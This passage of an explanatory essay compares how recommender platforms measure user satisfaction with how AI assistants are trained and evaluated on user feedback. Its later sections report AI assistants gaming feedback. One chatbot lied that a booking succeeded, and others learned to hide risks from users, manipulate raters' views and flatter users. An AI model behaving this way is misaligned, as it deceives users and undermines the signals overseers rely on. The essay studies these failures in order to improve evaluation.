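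With a weighted sum, the result depends on the weight given to harm. The magnet video leads the exercises by 0.15 before the penalty, but its harm score is 0.70 higher, so the exercises win once the weight exceeds about 0.21. No single weight is right for every set of candidates, because enough popularity can always offset some amount of harm. At a weight of 0.5, the magnet video finishes 0.20 behind, but it would win again if the exercises were so dull that their engagement and satisfaction added up to less than 1.35.

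The hard constraint prevents this for any video above the limit, but it depends entirely on the classifier. If the seller avoids explicit medical claims and the harm score drops to 0.45, the magnet video qualifies and wins with 1.70. The constraint also does nothing about clickbait, and if it were combined with threshold boosts, the X-ray video would still rank first.

Platforms often use something between a penalty and a hard constraint. YouTube demotes borderline videos instead of removing them, partly because people often disagree about what counts as misinformation. In 2021, its stated goal was to keep recommendation-driven views of these videos below 0.5% of all views. Facebook has varied its weights by subject. According to Cunningham and colleagues, in 2021 it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher in the feed.

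A harm term also needs data, and users give little of it. *USM* warns that recommenders tend to neglect negative feedback because it is scarce. A 2022 Facebook analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when Facebook added predicted dislikes to its ranking, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

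RLHF developers also have to reduce their goals to a single reward, and Meta used a weighted sum for its chatbot. A hard constraint is more difficult to apply to a language model than to a feed. A recommender can remove an unacceptable video from its list before showing the list, but a trained language model writes its response instead of choosing it from a list. Its developers can give unacceptable responses a very low reward during training, which makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out. They can also generate several responses and discard those that fail a check, which takes extra computation.

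Platforms often want to choose weights that maximise long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find them. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations, and past data mixes the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

A prediction's influence on the combined score also depends on its spread, not just its weight. When a predictor's probabilities are well calibrated, their standard deviation equals the standard deviation of the answers times the correlation between probabilities and answers. With 60% of viewers satisfied and a correlation of 0.2, which one platform reported, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.10. If engagement scores vary twice as much, equal weights will give engagement about twice the influence.

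Cut-offs are even more sensitive, because scarce answers and nonresponse bias both affect them. If those predictions follow a bell curve around 60%, only about 6% of videos exceed a cut-off of 75%. If nonresponse raises the average to 82% and the correlation stays the same, about 81% do. Google set its cut-off partly based on the answers it had received. That would compensate for a bias that affects all videos equally, but not for one that is stronger for comedy than for news.

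## What platform experience suggests for AI assistants

Platforms have ranked items by predicted survey answers for about a decade but have published little of what they learned. The fullest account comes from Cunningham and colleagues. At their workshop, 18 people from seven platforms, three universities and a research institute spent a day discussing and revising 20 propositions about ranking.

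One proposition was that ranking by survey answers helps retention. This is presented as established in the abstract of the resulting paper, but the evidence in the discussion is weaker. Some of the platforms' models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention and others did not, and the authors knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

Later tests filled part of this gap. Adjusting rankings using predicted survey answers raised sessions by 0.03% at Meta and a seven-day retention measure by 0.04% at Kuaishou. Gains of that size matter to a very large company but give others little reason to copy the method. A better reason is that surveys correct particular mistakes.

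### Stated approval corrects some errors in behavioural data

People often engage with things they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allowed drew more engagement on average, even when users said afterwards that they did not like them. An internal Facebook analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, found that users were less likely than average to call the most widely seen posts "good for the world", and more likely to call them bad for it.

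Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. They said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

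| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, the algorithm was slightly better than a chronological feed at giving people what they said they wanted. It was worse at choosing political tweets, so the error in the behavioural data was mostly limited to politics.

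The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and was less partisan and hostile.

However, the third feed may also have been more one-sided. Partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. A left-leaning reader, for example, would see fewer attacks on the left but about as many on the right. The feed's effect on readers' opinions of either side did not differ significantly from the engagement feed's.

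Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile tweets higher within each tie, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer showed people more content from their own side, as it had when it ranked tweets by approval alone.

This third feed was an exploratory addition to a study planned in advance. It drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. It also used people's real answers. A platform would have to predict most answers, so the benefits would probably be smaller.

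Developers of assistants already collect expressions of approval through hearts and thumbs ratings, but only from users who volunteer them. The equivalent of a survey would be a short question, asked after randomly chosen conversations, about whether the answer had helped. Many people would ignore it, and those who enjoy being agreed with would still approve of answers that agree with them.

### Approval does not detect falsehood or harm to others

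People can be satisfied with false content, whether it is a flat-earth video or a chatbot's answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in more than 500,000 interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used AI classifiers to flag interactions that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or make personal decisions for them. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

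In far fewer cases, the harm seemed to have happened already. Users could mark down only the harm they had noticed. Their approval was again above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had relied on Claude for a judgement or an action, which they often regretted.

The data does not show how the same users would have rated a better response. People who have such conversations may just rate more generously. Still, the ratings would probably be lower if these users had found the flagged behaviour unpleasant.

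Harm to other people is even less likely to affect a rating, because only the user can give one. In some conversations, Claude called people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship.

Approval can be evidence of accuracy if it comes from people who usually disagree. Twitter's Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, lets users attach corrections to tweets and favours notes that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Cunningham and colleagues cite Twitter research that found these notes were better at correcting false information and that users considered them more helpful. But a tweet has many readers, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has one, who asked for it. To copy Birdwatch, a developer would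 in effect have to hire a varied panel of raters to judge the answer.

Harm to third parties is harder to measure. The developer hears only the user's account, and the harm depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that one should always ask "Compared to what?" If someone would otherwise have consulted a friend who always takes their side, a flattering chatbot may make little difference. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. YouTube gave that job to outside evaluators and let their judgements override viewers' satisfaction, so the evaluators' mistakes override it too.

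### A feedback question should be checked against later outcomes

Small changes in wording can alter what a survey measures. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often seen answers change when a question asked whether a post would anger other people rather than the user. A company cannot tell from the wording alone which question will identify items that users are later glad they saw.

People also change their minds after acting on a response. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that some users sent a relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up on the draft would have counted as a success. The researchers could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message the following week.

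The easiest later outcome to measure is whether people come back. Kleinberg and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer this measure to time spent. In their model, people can prolong a visit on impulse, but the decision to start one is always deliberate.

Suppose each item takes time worth 1 unit to the user and gives 1.5 units of value for as long as the user wants something from the visit. After each item, there is a 10% chance that the user has had enough. The average visit then includes ten worthwhile items, for a net benefit of 10 × 0.5, or 5 units. A user who has had enough leaves unless the last item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability *p*. This adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) worthless items, each costing 1 unit:

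| *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit | Does the user come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +5 | yes |
| 0.5 | 11 | +4 | yes |
| 0.8 | 14 | +1 | yes |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 | no |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, visits become 40% longer while their benefit falls by 80%, and the user keeps returning. Beyond a *p* of about 0.83, the user quits. Retention is therefore a better measure than session length, since it eventually reflects the loss. But it shows only whether the benefit is above zero, so it drops only after most of the benefit is gone.

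Joe Edelman, who works on how AI systems could represent people's values, and other critics object that long-term satisfaction and retention can also reflect dependence. When people open an app out of habit or distress, their return isn't evidence of benefit. Sharma, McCain and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude compulsively about work, health and family, and asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Some kept returning after saying they meant to act independently. A retention measure would count these users as successes, although the analysis of such reliance drew on only 3,850 of 1.5 million conversations.

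The outcome used to judge survey questions can also reintroduce engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues judged questions by how well the answers predicted whether users came back the next day, but they counted a user as returning only if that user watched more than a minimum number of recommended videos, so someone who opened the app just to message a friend would not have counted.

OpenAI has responded to such concerns by saying that its goals match its users', because people who get real help will want more and will pay for it. That is plausible for users who can judge the help and can easily stop, but the critics are worried about the rest. A better reply is that reliance isn't always harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, and are no worse off for it.

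Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to use timing to distinguish people who return for instant gratification from those who return because the platform is useful. Their model assumes that the pull of instant gratification fades quickly, while the effect of real usefulness lasts. This could identify people who come back within the hour because a video left them wanting another. It would be less help with lasting dependence, which would look like usefulness.

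Another approach is to ask people what they are trying to achieve. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines long-term value by users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", which a platform may have to ask about directly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman and others, goes further by proposing explicit models of people's values that those people can inspect and debate. Suppose a user wants to learn to write job applications without help. If an assistant succeeded in teaching them, they would ask it for fewer applications, and a retention measure would record a loss.

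Retention will probably remain the more common measure, because users' goals change and take effort to state. Retention is safer to use as a warning than as a target. A fall in return visits is a reason to look for a problem, but a rise doesn't show that the assistant is helping without other evidence, such as whether users reached the goals they had set.

### The evaluating model should be separate from the one optimised

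Google used one satisfaction predictor to train its recommender and another to measure the result, so that errors in the first would not automatically count as improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider separation on platforms, with different measures for different decisions:

| Decision | Typical measures | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| Which items to show | predicted clicks, predicted quality | each visit |
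| Whether to launch a change | clicks, views, quality | 1–2 weeks |
| Whether a team met its goals | views, daily users, quality, compared with users who did not get the changes | 6–12 months |
| Whether the company met its goals | daily users, revenue, quality | ongoing |

Predicted clicks appear only in the first row. The later decisions use what users actually did, so a flaw in the click predictor alone cannot produce a good launch test result.

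Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied the same principle to a reward model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over users' judgements or decisions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 responses to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses selected the best ones, and a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged whether they did this. Selecting from more responses barely changed the share that did. The reward model did not appear to favour such responses, as users did in their thumbs ratings, but it did not reliably select against them either. The researchers could not have learned this from the reward model's own scores, which rise with stronger selection whatever the responses contain.

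Complete independence is hard to achieve. The Opus grader came from the same company as the models it was checking, and it sometimes classified responses differently for no apparent reason.

A measure kept separate from training can also lose its independence over time. Netflix (2024) reports that a new recommendation model may earn a higher proxy reward but do worse on long-term member satisfaction in live tests. Its engineers can then adjust the proxy until the live results improve. This is sensible, but after many rounds the live measure has become the target, with no independent check on it. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* warns that using a metric as a goal changes its meaning, and adds that companies need qualitative research to find out what to measure. For an assistant, that would include interviewing users and having people read conversations.

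### Good user metrics should not settle a launch

OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after users seemed to like it in an A/B test, although some expert testers were uneasy. Two platform experiments suggest that user metrics can mislead in either direction if a company measures them too early. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of users without the change. In the Facebook experiment mentioned earlier, removing quality terms raised activity in the first month but lowered it after two years. An ordinary launch test of one or two weeks might have led YouTube to reject its change and Facebook to approve removing the quality terms.

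It is less clear what developers should base launch decisions on instead. Few could wait two years, since they would have replaced the model by then. Broad measures of welfare rarely change enough to help. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change, comparing them with users who had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general well-being. According to an internal document, the company's measures of users' sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Testers' impressions are quicker to gather but vague, and a company that always deferred to them would put its staff's taste ahead of its users'.

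Platforms have had more success with narrow questions. Meta asked users whether they had experienced specific problems in the past seven days, such as bullying or misinformation, and Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes often affect these answers. A developer could similarly ask a random sample of users whether the assistant had told them something in the past week that turned out to be false. Users could report only the errors they had noticed, but they would have more time to notice them than when they click a feedback button beside an answer. Some platforms ask about the previous session at the start of the next one, which misses users who never return.

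Developers could also keep a small group of users on the older model for several months, as platforms do when they withhold new features from some users. This could reveal slow damage that a short test had missed, though it wouldn't prevent a bad launch. Before the launch, developers could require good user metrics but still stop the release if the model failed a test of accuracy or sycophancy.

### An assistant can change its rater's views

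All these methods become less reliable if a system can change the views of the people who judge it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this possibility. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them and would score the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100.

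If doing nothing scores 0, the total after *H* steps of conspiracy theories is

−100 + 100 · (*H* − 1)

This is −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob. He would have been appalled by the change beforehand, but is delighted with it afterwards.

The result depends on which Bob does the scoring. Write θ for his state of mind, *s* for the situation and *a* for the system's action. Two possible objectives are:

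real-time reward: Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θₜ)

final reward: Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ_H)

The first reward scores each action by Bob's views at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over many steps come closest to this. The second, the final reward, scores every action by his views at the end. They compare it to RLHF for language models, because raters judge a response after reading it. Under the final reward, a single step is enough to reward changing Bob's views, because the converted Bob gives +100 to the conspiracy theory that changed his mind.

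The comparison with RLHF fits ordinary users better than it fits hired raters. A response can persuade a hired rater too, but the model has no information about that rater to exploit. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* points out that this protection disappears when raters hold the conversation themselves, as ordinary users do.

That study also tested a case much like Bob's. Simulated users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. The researchers concede that this set-up was unrealistic. In a separate test, they let a model trained on gullible users reason before it answered. Its reasoning almost always justified harmful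 advice as good for the user, so a developer who read it might not recognise the manipulation.

Recommenders can influence people too, but experiments have found little lasting effect on their attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite tests of up to three months in which changing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on how users felt about their political opponents. These results are only weakly reassuring about assistants, because a recommender can only choose from existing items, while an assistant can ask why someone disagrees and write a reply to that exact objection.

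Carroll and colleagues considered several remedies. Planning fewer steps ahead rules out slow manipulation but not clickbait, which needs only one step. Scoring everything by a person's original views can keep the person from changing them, so if Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one. A stricter rule allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case permits only doing nothing. All eight objectives they compared either permitted undesirable influence or were too cautious.

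Forbidding all influence would also make some assistants pointless, since a good tutor is supposed to change what a student thinks. A survey can show whether the student approves before or after the lessons, but not which answer should count.

### Some tasks have checkable results, but advice rarely does

In other respects, assistants are easier to judge than recommenders. A platform can't look up whether an evening of videos was well spent. Developers can often check mathematics and code automatically, and they can also check whether an assistant has completed a task such as booking a ticket. In the simulated booking task described earlier, users could not see the error message, so they approved when the chatbot lied that the booking had succeeded. The message was still in the system's records, so a reward based on those records would have counted the lie as a failure.

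When a task's results can be checked, developers can rely on those results and use human approval for matters such as tone. But a program can pass its tests and still be insecure, and a correct answer can include flattery.

People also use assistants for tasks with no such check. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a study in which OpenAI and a Harvard economist analysed 1.58 million messages to ChatGPT. Guidance accounted for 28.3% of use, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%. Some guidance, such as how to reset a router, has a checkable result, but advice about a marriage or a career usually doesn't.

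In an earlier version of the study of sycophantic advice, Cheng (2025) notes that personal questions lack a ground truth, so users and developers struggle to recognise sycophancy in a single answer. For example, a user might write that they think they did something wrong, and the assistant might reply that they did what was right for them. A test that looks for agreement with stated beliefs would pass this reply because it contradicts the user, even though it may be what the user hoped to hear.

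Satisfaction is also weaker evidence of quality for advice than for entertainment. Enjoyment is much of the point of a comedy video, so a viewer's rating is direct evidence of whether it worked. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may be pleased with the answer that evening and learn a year later that it was bad advice. Researchers can look for a general bias by comparing answers with the judgments other people have already made in many cases, as Cheng and colleagues did with Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed. But those judgments are also a form of human approval, and they come from strangers who had heard only one side.
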